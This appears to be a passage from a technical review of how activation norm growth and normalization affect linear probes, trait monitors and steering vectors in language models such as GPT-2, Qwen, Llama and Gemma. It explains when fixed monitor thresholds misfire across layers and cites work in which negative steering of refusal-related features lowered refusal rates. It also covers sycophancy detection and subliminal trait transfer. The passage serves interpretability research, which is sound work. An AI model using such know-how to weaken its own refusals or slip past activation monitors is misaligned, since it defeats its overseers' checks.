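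Centring is also unnecessary regardless of such measurements. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that one can move centring into earlier parts of a pre-norm model. If the embeddings and all sublayer outputs have a mean of zero, their sum does too, so LayerNorm's centring subtracts nothing. One can then replace every LayerNorm in the model with RMSNorm without changing what the model computes.

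### How early content becomes diluted

Normalization preserves the size of a trait's component relative to the whole activation, so the component can shrink in a sublayer's input even if it stays constant in the residual stream. Suppose an early layer writes a trait component of size 5 into a stream of norm 100, and later layers leave it unchanged. The component starts at 5% of the norm. If the norm then grows by 5% per layer for 30 layers, it reaches 432, and the component's share falls to 1.2%. The raw projection stays at 5, but in a model as wide as GPT-2 XL (√d = 40), the normalized projection falls from 2.0 to 0.46, ignoring the gains.

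Dilution also depends on the token because, as Figliolia and Millidge point out, a layer can't adjust its output to each token's norm. If a layer writes a trait component of size 5 to two tokens with norms of 50 and 100, the component is 10% of the first token's norm and 5% of the second's.

Later layers can still use the trait's component when it makes up a small share of the residual stream, because their weights can respond strongly to its direction. Joseph Miller tested how far back GPT2-XL's layers depend on earlier outputs by giving each sublayer only the sum of the most recent k layers' outputs instead of the full residual stream. With the smallest values of k, the model's loss (its prediction error) was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the unmodified model. The loss fell smoothly as k increased, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers.

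This suggests that older outputs matter less, as expected from dilution, but that outputs from 10 to 25 layers back still matter a good deal. Dilution is only moderate over these distances. At the 4.5% growth per layer measured in GPT2-XL, a component keeps 64% of its original share after 10 layers and 33% after 25.

The experiment understates the importance of distant outputs. A limit of 25 layers doesn't affect the first 25 layers, because they have no older content to lose, so in a 48-layer model the larger values of k test only the later part of the network. Removing old content also gives the sublayers inputs unlike those in training, which could raise the loss even where the old content was of little use. GPT-2 small appeared to have too few layers to show a clear limit.

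### What a linear probe can absorb

If a researcher trains a probe on the residual stream instead of the normalized copy, the probe's weights can make up for most of what the normalization layer does. Take a linear probe on the output of LayerNorm, with weights w and a constant c. It classifies the trait as present when its score is above zero. Substituting the formula for LayerNorm gives

w·LayerNorm(h) + c = (v·h) / σ + c′

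where v is γ ⊙ w after centring, and c′ is c + w·β. Three of the four operations thus disappear into a new weight vector and a new constant.

| Operation | Where it occurs | Can a linear probe absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | LayerNorm | Yes, in its weights |
| Division by the token's own scale | both | No |
| Gain | both | Yes, in its weights |
| Bias | LayerNorm | Yes, in its constant |

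The division is different because σ varies from token to token, while a probe has only one set of weights. A probe on the normalized copy detects the trait when v·h is greater than −c′σ, so its threshold in residual-stream units is proportional to the token's σ. A linear probe on the stream itself has a fixed threshold. The two probes can classify every token the same way if σ is constant across tokens or if c′ is zero, since dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. With the spreads in the table above, the threshold would typically vary between tokens by about 5% in GPT-Neo and about 44% in Llama-2-7B.

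Dividing by σ preserves some comparisons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which estimates how strongly the parts of a model influence one another through the stream, notes that the division scales all of a given reader's inputs by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Likewise, if a researcher projects one token's activation onto several trait directions, the division doesn't affect which trait scores highest, though it can affect which of several tokens scores highest on one trait.

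In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured how much the division affects a probe that detects grammar. Their probe maps each word's activation into a 64-dimensional space. They train it so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. They reconstruct the tree from these distances and measure the share of true links it contains. For the 12-layer GPT-2-base, they trained one set of probes on the residual stream and another on the normalized copies. This comparison isolates the division because the probe can absorb the centring and the gain, and the bias cancels out since the probe uses only differences between activations.

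Normalizing the residual stream made almost no difference to the probes' performance. The best probe recovered 77.55% of the links from the residual stream and 77.41% from the normalized copies, a difference of about 47 of the 33,686 links in the development set. With only one probe trained per condition, that difference could easily be chance. Averaged over all the probed locations in the network, probes on the normalized copies scored 0.5 percentage points lower. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest locations, where the residual stream's norm grows sharply.

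This is good evidence that either version of the activation can be used to test whether a layer contains grammatical information, at least in a small model. A trait monitor depends more on the norm. Vigneaux and colleagues trained a new probe at every point, so no probe had to work at a scale it hadn't been trained on. Their reconstruction also depends only on which distances within a sentence are shorter than others, so scaling all the words of a sentence equally would leave the tree unchanged. But when a monitor applies one threshold to tokens from different texts, a change of scale can change which tokens exceed it.

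Attempts to remove normalization also suggest that the per-token division matters little in some models. The post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes removing the LayerNorms from GPT-2 small one by one while training continues. One reason this seemed feasible was that σ varies little between samples, so a constant might replace it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the approach to GPT-2 XL. But the weights of these models could adapt during the added training, so the results don't show that one can ignore the division in the original models.

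The same work found that treating σ as fixed can cause large errors. Researchers usually do this in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes directly to its next-token scores. The method's error was 50% in models with LayerNorm and 0% in models without it. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, was no more accurate in models without LayerNorm, although earlier work had suggested it would be.

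### A normalization layer that weakened steering

A direction can be clearly present in the residual stream and still have little effect on the next block. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found an example in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer mathematics model. They used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector at one layer at a time, with the rest of the model frozen, and measured the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. Without steering, the model scored 14.3.

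| Layer whose output they steered | Score with random sampling | Score with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

The vectors at layers 23 and 24 helped much less than those on either side. The gap shrank but remained with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. Llama3.1-8B-It, the other model studied, showed no comparable drop in the middle of the network.

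To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at each step between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization did about as well as the one at layer 25's output. They concluded that this normalization layer limits the effect of vectors that pass through it. A raw projection at the output of layer 24 would not have revealed the problem, because adding a vector to the stream raises the projection onto that vector by its full length, regardless of its effect on the next block.

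The experiment identifies the normalization layer responsible but not the operation within it. Qwen2.5 models use RMSNorm, so the only possible operations are the division and the gain. Ordinary norm growth is an unlikely explanation, because the stream's norm is usually even larger one layer later, where steering worked well. The norm might be unusually large at the output of layer 24, or layer 25's gains might be small on the coordinates that a useful steering vector needs. Comparing the stream's norm and the gains at layer 25 with those at neighbouring layers would help decide between these two. The experiment is also less informative about the vector at layer 23, which has to pass through all of layer 24 before it reaches that normalization layer.

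## Directions, thresholds and steering tests of fixed size

A probe's threshold and a steering coefficient are both lengths, measured in the same units as the activations. Choosing a value at one layer and reusing it where activations are longer or shorter therefore changes the test.

### When every activation is s times longer

Suppose the activations at one layer equal those at another multiplied by a positive constant s. Both layers then contain the same information about the trait. The difference in means is also multiplied by s, while its unit direction u stays the same. The scores change as follows.

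| Score | First layer | Second layer | Growth factor if s = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine score | u·h / ‖h‖ | u·(sh) / ‖sh‖ = u·h / ‖h‖ | 1 |
| Raw projection | u·h | u·(sh) = s(u·h) | 4.9 |
| Dot product with the difference in means d | d·h | (sd)·(sh) = s²(d·h) | 24 |

The value 4.9 is GPT2-XL's growth factor from layer 5 to layer 41. The last row contains s² because both the activation and d lengthen. Such a score, for example Sun and Zhang's altruism score, could therefore rise 24-fold across layers with no change in the alignment between the two vectors. If a researcher uses the first layer's d at every layer, only the activation lengthens and the score grows by a factor of s.

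A trained probe can adapt to norm growth if the researcher refits it at each layer. When activations become s times larger, training can make the weights s times smaller, which leaves the score unchanged. But many training methods penalize large weights, and this penalty affects probes on shorter activations more because they need larger weights to produce the same score.

Real layers are never exact copies, and the direction may lengthen faster or more slowly than the activations. If activations become s times longer and the difference in means t times longer, their dot product grows by s × t at the same cosine. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) reports mean norms from about 244 to 391 across three neighbouring layers of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the difference in means between emotional and neutral scenes has a length of 33 to 59. If the lowest values come from one layer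 and the highest from another, s is 1.6 and t is 1.8, and the dot product would nearly triple within two layers.

### Reusing a threshold

A threshold τ on the raw projection is the same as a cosine threshold of τ/r, where r is the activation's norm, so an activation with a larger norm can pass with weaker alignment to the direction.

In a made-up example, a trait's cosine scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, around an average of 0.15 on texts that show the trait and 0.05 on texts that don't. At a layer where all norms are 50, a researcher sets the threshold at a raw projection of 5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.10, halfway between the two averages. The table gives the errors at other layers, where the cosines are the same but the norms differ.

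| Norm | Cosine needed to pass | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | under 0.1% | 95% |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 50 (original layer) | 0.10 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 75 | 0.067 | 29% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 50% | under 0.1% |

The errors grow faster with the unnormalized difference in means. An increase in norm from 50 to 75 multiplies those scores by 2.25 instead of 1.5, and 57% of the texts without the trait then pass the threshold.

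The two classes are equally well separated in every row. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a random text with the trait scores higher than a random text without it. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it would be the same at all five layers and would not show that the threshold fails at four of them.

The errors can be larger when a raw threshold is reused in another model. Gupta and colleagues reported average norms of 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B and 12 in Llama-3-8B. At those norms, a cosine of 0.10 corresponds to a raw projection of about 81 in GPT-Neo and 1.2 in Llama. A Llama activation of average norm could not reach a threshold of 81 even if it pointed exactly along Llama's own trait direction. In GPT-Neo, a threshold of 1.2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.0015, so almost any positive projection would pass.

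Multiplying the threshold by s corrects for a pure change of scale. But layers and models also differ in where neutral text falls along the direction and how widely scores spread, so the researcher still has to check error rates on labelled examples from the new layer.

### Steering with a fixed coefficient

When steering with a direction has no effect, researchers may conclude that the direction merely correlates with the trait, or that the trait is absent. Both conclusions depend on having chosen a suitable coefficient.

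To see why, write the activation as a part along u and a part along v, a unit vector at right angles to u:

h = r(c·u + √(1 − c²)·v)

Here r is the norm and c the cosine score. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use the same decomposition, and one of the methods they compare chooses a separate coefficient for each token so that every token reaches a target cosine. Adding α·u changes only the part along u, so the new cosine is

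g = (rc + α) / √((rc + α)² + r²(1 − c²))

Solving for α gives the coefficient that reaches a target cosine g:

α = r(g√(1 − c²) / √(1 − g²) − c)

The required coefficient is proportional to the activation's norm. For an activation that starts at right angles to the direction (c = 0), reaching a cosine of 0.3 takes a coefficient of 15.7 at norm 50 and 62.9 at norm 200. The next table shows the cosine each coefficient produces at three norms.

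| Norm | Coefficient 15.7 | Coefficient 62.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Along with the normalization layer's gains, these cosines determine how strongly the direction appears in the next sublayer's input. A coefficient of 15.7 could have a clear effect at norm 50 and almost none at norm 200, while 62.9 works at norm 200 but overwhelms the rest of the activation at norm 50. The coefficient needed also depends on the token's starting cosine. At norm 50, a token that starts at 0.1 needs a coefficient of 10.6 to reach 0.3, and one that starts at −0.1 needs 20.6.

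*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses norm growth to explain why the same coefficient has different effects at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, large coefficients lowered accuracy at early layers, and later layers generally gave better results.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, show how a fixed range of coefficients can make working directions look inert. They took their directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. They tested up to 100 refusal-related features per layer in two Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they tried eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, none of the coefficients did this for 3% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. The features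 that failed this test still affected refusal, since a coefficient of −20 substantially lowered refusal rates. Khan and colleagues conclude that these features needed larger positive coefficients than those tested.

Longer activations at layer 36 would explain this, but so would having fewer blocks left to act on the added vector, or the different set of features at each layer. The automatic classifier also detected only 57.5% of refusals, so some features may have reached the threshold without being counted. Norm growth alone doesn't explain the results for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The share of failing features rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22, as expected, but at layer 24 the model's output became incoherent at high coefficients. If norm growth were all that mattered, the same coefficients should have had a weaker effect at layer 24.

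An oversized coefficient can also produce a false positive, because adding almost any sufficiently long vector changes what a model does. Researchers therefore compare the trait direction with random directions of the same length. In Zhou's model, adding the fear direction raised the share of images the model labelled fearful by 46 percentage points, but a random vector of equal length also raised it by 9, so the whole 46-point increase can't be credited to the fear direction.

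If steering has no effect, the researcher has to increase the coefficient until the output starts to break down, to show that the steering vector was large enough to affect the model. Even then, the direction may work at another layer, as Sinii and colleagues' vectors did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### An audit of steerability and model size

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined whether choices of this kind can create an apparent scaling law. They audited 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To keep the family constant, they tested for a trend with size only in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

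For each concept, such as Paris, Wu and colleagues took the difference in means between sentences about it and neutral sentences, and added this direction while the model read neutral prompts. Their default procedure added the raw difference in means with one coefficient at one fixed layer, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew with every step up in model size, as if larger models had become steerable. Wu and colleagues point out that the steering literature doesn't claim this. They were testing what an uncalibrated analysis would suggest, so the audit doesn't overturn an established finding.

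The default procedure steers each model by a different amount relative to its residual stream's norm. With a coefficient of 1, it added the difference in means, whose length ranged from 12% of the norm in one model to 27% in another, with no clear relation to model size.

The corrected procedure changed three things. It scaled the direction to length one and set its strength as a fraction of the residual norm. It used some of 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength, and the others to measure the effect. It measured the effect as the change in the log-probability of words for the target concept relative to words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. A concept passed if its own direction raised this relative log-probability, the control's direction lowered it, and random directions did neither.

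| Qwen3 model | Effect, chosen layer and strength | Pass rate, chosen layer and strength | Pass rate, fixed layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.4 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B | 17.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4B | 6.9 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 8B | 13.2 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 14B | 13.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last column also uses norm-based units, but with a vector whose length equals the residual norm, added two thirds of the way through the network. When Wu and colleagues used the data to choose the layer, every model did best at about 80% of its depth, so these figures alone might wrongly suggest that steering stops working in larger models. The two pass rates aren't strictly comparable, because the fixed setting came from an earlier analysis with fewer concepts, but they suggest that good units don't make up for a badly chosen layer.

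With the corrected procedure, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues interpret this as no detectable trend but acknowledge that a moderate rise remains possible. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because they resampled concepts while keeping the same five models, and the effect varies widely between models. An ordinary regression through the five effects in the table gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five separately trained models are too few to distinguish a trend with size from differences in how Qwen trained them.

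The audit also does not establish how much the units contributed to the apparent rise. In a further analysis, Wu and colleagues kept the target-versus-control measure and varied the other two choices, which gave four combinations. None showed a significant trend, so raw units did not reproduce the rise once the measure had changed. With raw units and a fixed layer and strength, the slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62). With both choices corrected, it was +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05), and they attribute the much wider interval to using three test prompts per concept instead of six.

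Wu and colleagues infer that the rise depended on all three default choices together and that correcting any one of them removes it. Their analysis supports this for correcting the measure, but it includes no combination with the original first-token measure, so it can't show whether correcting the units alone would also remove the rise. The direction-to-norm ratios are another reason for doubt, because a dose that goes up and down as models get larger is unlikely, by itself, to produce an effect that only goes up.

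The audit does establish that concept directions had a real effect in models of every size tested. Among the larger models, for which Wu and colleagues tried fewer layers and strengths, the effect ranged from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B, and every confidence interval lay above zero. They also fitted probes that predict a city's latitude and longitude from its activation, and these worked in all 17 models. Such a probe needs no steering coefficient, and refitting it in each model lets its weights adjust to that model's scale.

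### Units of steering strength

Within one layer of one model, units of steering strength differ only by a constant factor, apart from differences between tokens. The choice of unit matters when a strength has to carry over to another layer, model or trait. Recent work uses three main units.

| Unit | Vector added at strength k | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The token's norm | k × ‖h‖ × u | share of each token's own length |
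| The layer's mean norm | k × (mean of ‖h‖) × u | share of the average token's length |
| The class contrast | k × d | multiple of the difference between the class means |

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the steering vector in proportion to each token's norm. Tokens that start with the same cosine score then end with the same cosine score, whatever their norms. Small steering strengths are also easy to interpret, because adding a vector with 10% of a token's norm, at right angles to the token's activation, gives a cosine of just under 0.10.

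The second method scales the steering vector to the mean norm and adds the same vector to every token, so tokens with small norms turn further than tokens with large ones. At a strength of 0.15 and a mean norm of 100, the vector has length 15, which is 30% of a token with norm 50 and 7.5% of one with norm 200. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes its steering strength in Llama-3.1-8B relative to the mean norm, which is 10.45 at the chosen layer. The strongest positive push is less than 30% of that. To compare its seven models, the paper also reports a relative coefficient, which is the raw coefficient divided by a layer-specific scale.

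*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) scales each vector to the norm of the mean activation, which is easy to confuse with the mean of the activation norms. The norm of the mean is never larger than the mean of the norms, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For example, two activations of length 100 at right angles have a mean norm of 100, but their average has a norm of about 71.

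Zhou argues for measuring steering strength in units of the class contrast. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vector as long as the residual norm would be about seven times as long as any difference between classes in the data. Zhou expected adding such a vector to move the activation far outside anything the model had encountered in training and to produce degenerate text. With the class contrast, a strength of 1 moves the activation by as much as a frightening scene differs from a neutral one. In Zhou's application, which assesses earthquake damage from photographs, a strength of 0.5 was enough to raise the share of unsafe buildings that the model recognized as unsafe from 27% to 76%, though the model also became more likely to call safe buildings unsafe.

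This is a good argument against using the full norm as the default steering strength, but the norm still works as a unit because one can choose a smaller fraction of it. Half a class contrast in Zhou's model, for example, is about 7% of the norm.

Zhou steers by adding multiples of the difference in means at its original length, which is the "raw" unit that Wu and colleagues criticize. The two works judge this unit differently because they make different comparisons. Zhou compares three neighbouring layers of one model, where the unit stays at 14% to 15% of the norm if the lowest difference goes with the lowest norm and the highest with the highest. Wu and colleagues compare Qwen3 models, across which the unit's share of the norm more than doubled.

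If all activations become s times longer, so does the unnormalized difference in means d, and a steering vector k × d remains the same share of the stream. A fixed multiple of the unit direction u becomes a smaller share. Steering with d therefore adapts to a pure change of scale, although d gives the least comparable probe readings because projecting activations onto it multiplies the readings by s². Steering with a fixed k fails to adapt only to the extent that the contrast and the norm grow at different rates.

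Steering by a fraction of the norm measures how the model responds when a given share of the next sublayer's input changes, whereas steering by a class contrast measures how it responds to a shift as large as the one between the two sets of examples. If a larger model represents Paris with a smaller share of its activation than a smaller model does, steering both by the same fraction of the norm would push the larger model further beyond its natural range.

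In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports steering strength both as a coefficient on a version of the class contrast and relative to the residual-stream norm. At each layer, Raj scales the directions for seven behaviours to their average length, varies the coefficient from −2 to 2, and divides the length of the added vector by the layer's mean norm. The search for the best layer starts with coefficients of −1 and 1 at every layer, and it doesn't correct for the weaker steering this produces where the contrast is small relative to the stream, although the norm-based measure shows the difference.

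Another weakness of the class contrast d is that sampling noise makes it longer. If activations scatter around their class mean at a typical distance R, the noise adds about R²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) to the squared length of d, where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes. With 5 and 10 examples, about what Wu and colleagues used per concept, noise alone would give d a length of 0.55R. With 211 in each class, as in Zhou's data, it would be 0.10R. Two studies may therefore find directions of different lengths only because they used different numbers of examples.

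Neither unit guarantees that equal strengths have equal effects. In Zhou's tests, a full class contrast of fear lowered the model's accuracy at recognizing emotions from 61% to 34%, perhaps partly because the pushes at neighbouring layers add up. For sadness, even half a contrast made the model label nearly every image as sad. Wu and colleagues caution that equal fractions of the norm need not have equal effects in different models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they got fluent text about Paris at 20% of the norm and endless repetition of "Parisian" at 35%.

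*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) steers single neurons in six models and expresses the dose at which output collapses as a multiple of a predicted budget. Within a model, this multiple stays of order one even though the residual norm varies about tenfold across layers. The multiple varies more between model families, averaging about 1.5 in Qwen and Llama models but only 0.31 in Gemma. The paper links this difference to how many dimensions the activations occupy, since Gemma's lie close to a single line. But that property accounts for only about a third of the variation between the six models, and mostly because of Gemma.

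## Comparing one trait across layers

Researchers often measure a trait at every layer, plot the scores against depth, and report the layer where the trait appears or is strongest. If the score is a raw projection, it tends to rise with depth because the activation's norm grows, even when its alignment with the trait direction is constant. Suppose the cosine score is 0.10 at every layer, and the norm starts at 50 and grows by 4.5% per layer, as it does in the middle of GPT2-XL. The raw projection starts at 5 and passes 10 after 16 layers. A researcher with a threshold of 10 would conclude that the trait appears there, although only the norm has changed.

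### A profile that mostly follows the norm

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, report a layer profile of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention the trait. They trained copies of Qwen to prefer owls and had them continue number sequences. They then trained fresh copies on the numbers alone, and repeated this with each new generation up to the tenth.

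At each layer, the trait direction was the difference between the teachers' mean activation and the original model's on the same prompts. A model's score was how far its activation had moved from the original model's along that direction.

The mean score rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, but Vo and colleagues attribute most of this rise to norm growth. As a share of the layer's mean norm, the score was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. So the trait's share of the activation grew in the first half of the network and then levelled off.

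At layer 28, the mean score fell by 31% to 108.4. The mean norm also fell by 31%, from 410.8 to 285.2, so the score was 38% of the norm both before and after the drop. The last layer can differ in scale because its activations are recorded after the final normalization. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that this is true of the last-layer activations it analyses, and gives it as the likely cause of a sudden drop in their cosine similarity. It could also explain Qwen's smaller norm if Vo and colleagues recorded layer 28 after the final normalization.

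*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) also had trouble with the last layers. In a 46-layer Gemma model, the mean norm grew from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. The paper compares the relationships among emotions at each layer with those at layer 31, and the match weakened over the last five layers. The paper attributes this to an abrupt change in the norm and treats the layers from 42 onward as not comparable. Leaving them out is sensible, but the norm is a doubtful explanation because the match starts to weaken at layer 41, before the abrupt change between layers 42 and 43.

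Another way to remove a layer's scale is to divide each score by a reference score from the same layer. In the owl experiment, the teachers scored 11 to 12 at layer 8, 48 to 50 at layer 16 and 158 to 170 at layer 24. The tenth-generation models kept 47%, 58% and 58% of those scores. Vo and colleagues chose not to use the cosine here because it detects only a change of direction, and a copy can also lose the trait if its activation moves less far from the original model's. However, a formula from Shafran and colleagues implies that a ratio of projections still depends on the norms if the two sets of activations differ in length.

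### Which layer is strongest?

This invented example has three layers. The gap is the distance between the two classes' mean projections, and the spread is the standard deviation of the projections within a class.

| Layer | Norm | Gap | Spread | Gap as a share of the norm | Standardized separation (gap / spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 60 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
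| 28 | 240 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

The raw gap is largest at layer 28. It is useful for choosing a steering coefficient in units of the class contrast, but it measures the trait's strength poorly because the norm grows twelvefold from layer 8 to layer 28, while the gap grows less than fivefold.

The gap is largest at layer 8 as a share of the norm. This share is the right score for measuring how much the trait changes the next sublayer's input, ignoring the effect of the gains.

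Standardized separation is largest at layer 16, which makes that layer the best place for a monitor. If the projections are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the class means misclassifies 2.3% of texts at layer 16, compared with 11% at layer 8 and 16% at layer 28. The norm doesn't affect these error rates, because rescaling a layer changes the gap between the means and the spread by the same factor.

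Steering tests where the trait can affect the model's replies, which none of these scores measures. Vo and colleagues steered the original model at one layer at a time, with a vector 93% as long as that layer's mean norm. Steering at layer 26 produced a mention of owls in 98% of replies, but steering at any of layers 1 to 20 did so in at most 2%, even though the probe had found the trait at all of those layers. Norm growth can't explain the difference because the vector grew with the norm. However, they read the trait at the last token of the prompt but steered every token of the reply, which weakens the comparison.

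### What trait studies plot

Some published profiles use raw distances. *CLUE* (2025) plots the distance between the mean activation changes of a model's successful and failed runs. It also includes plots where the two classes overlap in early layers and form compact clusters in the final ones. The clusters are better evidence of growing separation than the distance curve, because the distance would also rise if the activations only got longer.

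*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports the length of a persona direction computed as an unnormalized difference in means. In a Llama model, the length grew from 0.1 at layer 0 to 4.9 at layer 20 and 61 at layer 32. In a Qwen model, it grew from 0.2 to 37 at layer 20 and 135 at layer 27. The paper interprets this growth as information accumulating in the residual stream, but larger activations could also explain it. Comparing the persona direction with a refusal direction at the same layer avoids this ambiguity. The cosine between them was negative at nearly every layer, reaching about −0.23 in the middle of Llama.

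*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) warns that raw distance is misleading when the scatter within classes varies between layers. It divides the distance by the total scatter:

S = ‖mean of A − mean of B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here tr Σ is a class's variance summed over all coordinates. Rescaling a layer leaves S unchanged, but unlike standardized separation, S counts variance in every direction, not only along the trait direction. If a block adds content that varies from text to text perpendicular to the trait direction, S falls, even though a threshold along that direction works as well as before. The paper acknowledges that its denominator ignores the direction of the variance.

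Work on sycophancy often plots classification results, which norm growth can't inflate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computes a difference-in-means direction at each layer and reports its AUROC. In Llama 3.3 70B, the directions from layers 5 to 20 don't distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, while those from layers 65 to 80 separate the two almost perfectly.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found almost no change in accuracy with depth. A classifier refitted at each probed layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sorted texts into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 94.5% to 97.3% accuracy. Accuracy was already 95.3% at layer 5, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across the five test splits, which is about as large as the whole difference between layers. There is therefore no good reason to say that sycophancy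 appears at one particular layer. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Wording may be enough to separate a flattering reply from a rejecting one, but separating sycophantic from sincere agreement probably requires the model to have computed whether the user is right.

Comparing patterns of similarity also avoids the effects of scale. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) measures how similar 385 personality traits are to one another inside a model and correlates this pattern with the human one. The correlation peaked at layer 20 under all three ways of prompting the model, though any single trait may be strongest at a different layer.

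### When a falling cosine isn't a loss

Dividing by the norm can cause the opposite mistake. When later blocks add other content, a trait's cosine score can fall even if the model hasn't discarded the trait.

Suppose the gap in the invented example stayed at 2.0 at all three layers. Its share of the norm would be 0.10 at layer 8, 0.033 at layer 16 and 0.008 at layer 28, a fall of more than 90% even though nothing was removed. If the added content were orthogonal to the trait direction, the spread would also stay at 0.8, so the standardized separation would remain 2.5 and a probe at layer 28 would be as accurate as one at layer 8.

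In the original version of the example, the trait's gap grows from 2.0 to 9.6 while its share of the norm falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Later blocks increase the difference between the classes, but they increase the overall norm by a larger factor.

A researcher can distinguish dilution from removal by plotting the gap and the norm separately, using the same direction at every layer. A steady gap with a growing norm indicates dilution. A shrinking gap means that later blocks wrote against the direction.

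### One direction per layer or one for all

A layer profile also depends on whether the researcher computes a new direction at each layer or uses the same direction at every layer. Computing a new direction tests whether a layer distinguishes the classes at all, while reusing one tests whether the layer distinguishes them along that particular direction, such as one a monitor already uses.

The two gaps have a simple relationship. Let d be the difference in means at the layer under study, and let φ be the angle between d and the carried direction. Then

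gap along the carried direction = ‖d‖ × cos φ

For a re-estimated direction, φ is zero, so the gap equals the length of d. For a carried direction, dividing the gap by the norm or any other measure of scale does not remove the factor cos φ. If the carried direction is at right angles to the re-estimated one, the gap is zero under any rescaling.

The angle between the directions at two layers can grow even if the model never removes anything. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the difference in means at a later layer equals the earlier difference plus any differences the blocks in between have added. If these additions are always at right angles to the existing difference, applying layer 16's direction throughout the invented example gives the following gaps.

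| Layer | Gap, re-estimated direction | Gap, layer 16's direction | Second gap as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.070 |
| 28 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 0.018 |

With directions re-estimated at each layer, the gap keeps growing to layer 28, but with layer 16's direction it stops growing at layer 16, where its share of the norm also peaks. Both curves are correct, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the trait belongs to layer 16, when that is only the layer the direction came from.

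A trait's direction can change substantially within a few layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared risk-taking directions across layers in four models of 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 at a distance of two layers and close to the level of random directions at eight. The exception was a direction based on a risk-taking persona, which still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at a distance of 14 to 16 layers. At a cosine of 0.5, a direction carried over from another layer picks up only half the gap that a direction re-estimated at the new layer would.

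Two layers' directions for a trait can have a low cosine even when the earlier difference remains intact, because later layers add new differences to it. If everything added were at right angles to the earlier direction, the cosine would equal the earlier direction's length divided by the later one's. For the persona direction mentioned above, that ratio is 0.08 between layers 20 and 32 in Llama and 0.27 between layers 20 and 27 in Qwen.

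A trait vector can change direction at different layers from ordinary activations. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared persona vectors with ordinary activations from 1,000 general questions, tracking how each changed direction through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The sharp turns came at different layers, and in Llama the ordinary activations showed no marked change where the persona vectors turned. Correcting for the general movement of activations would therefore not have aligned the persona vectors across layers.

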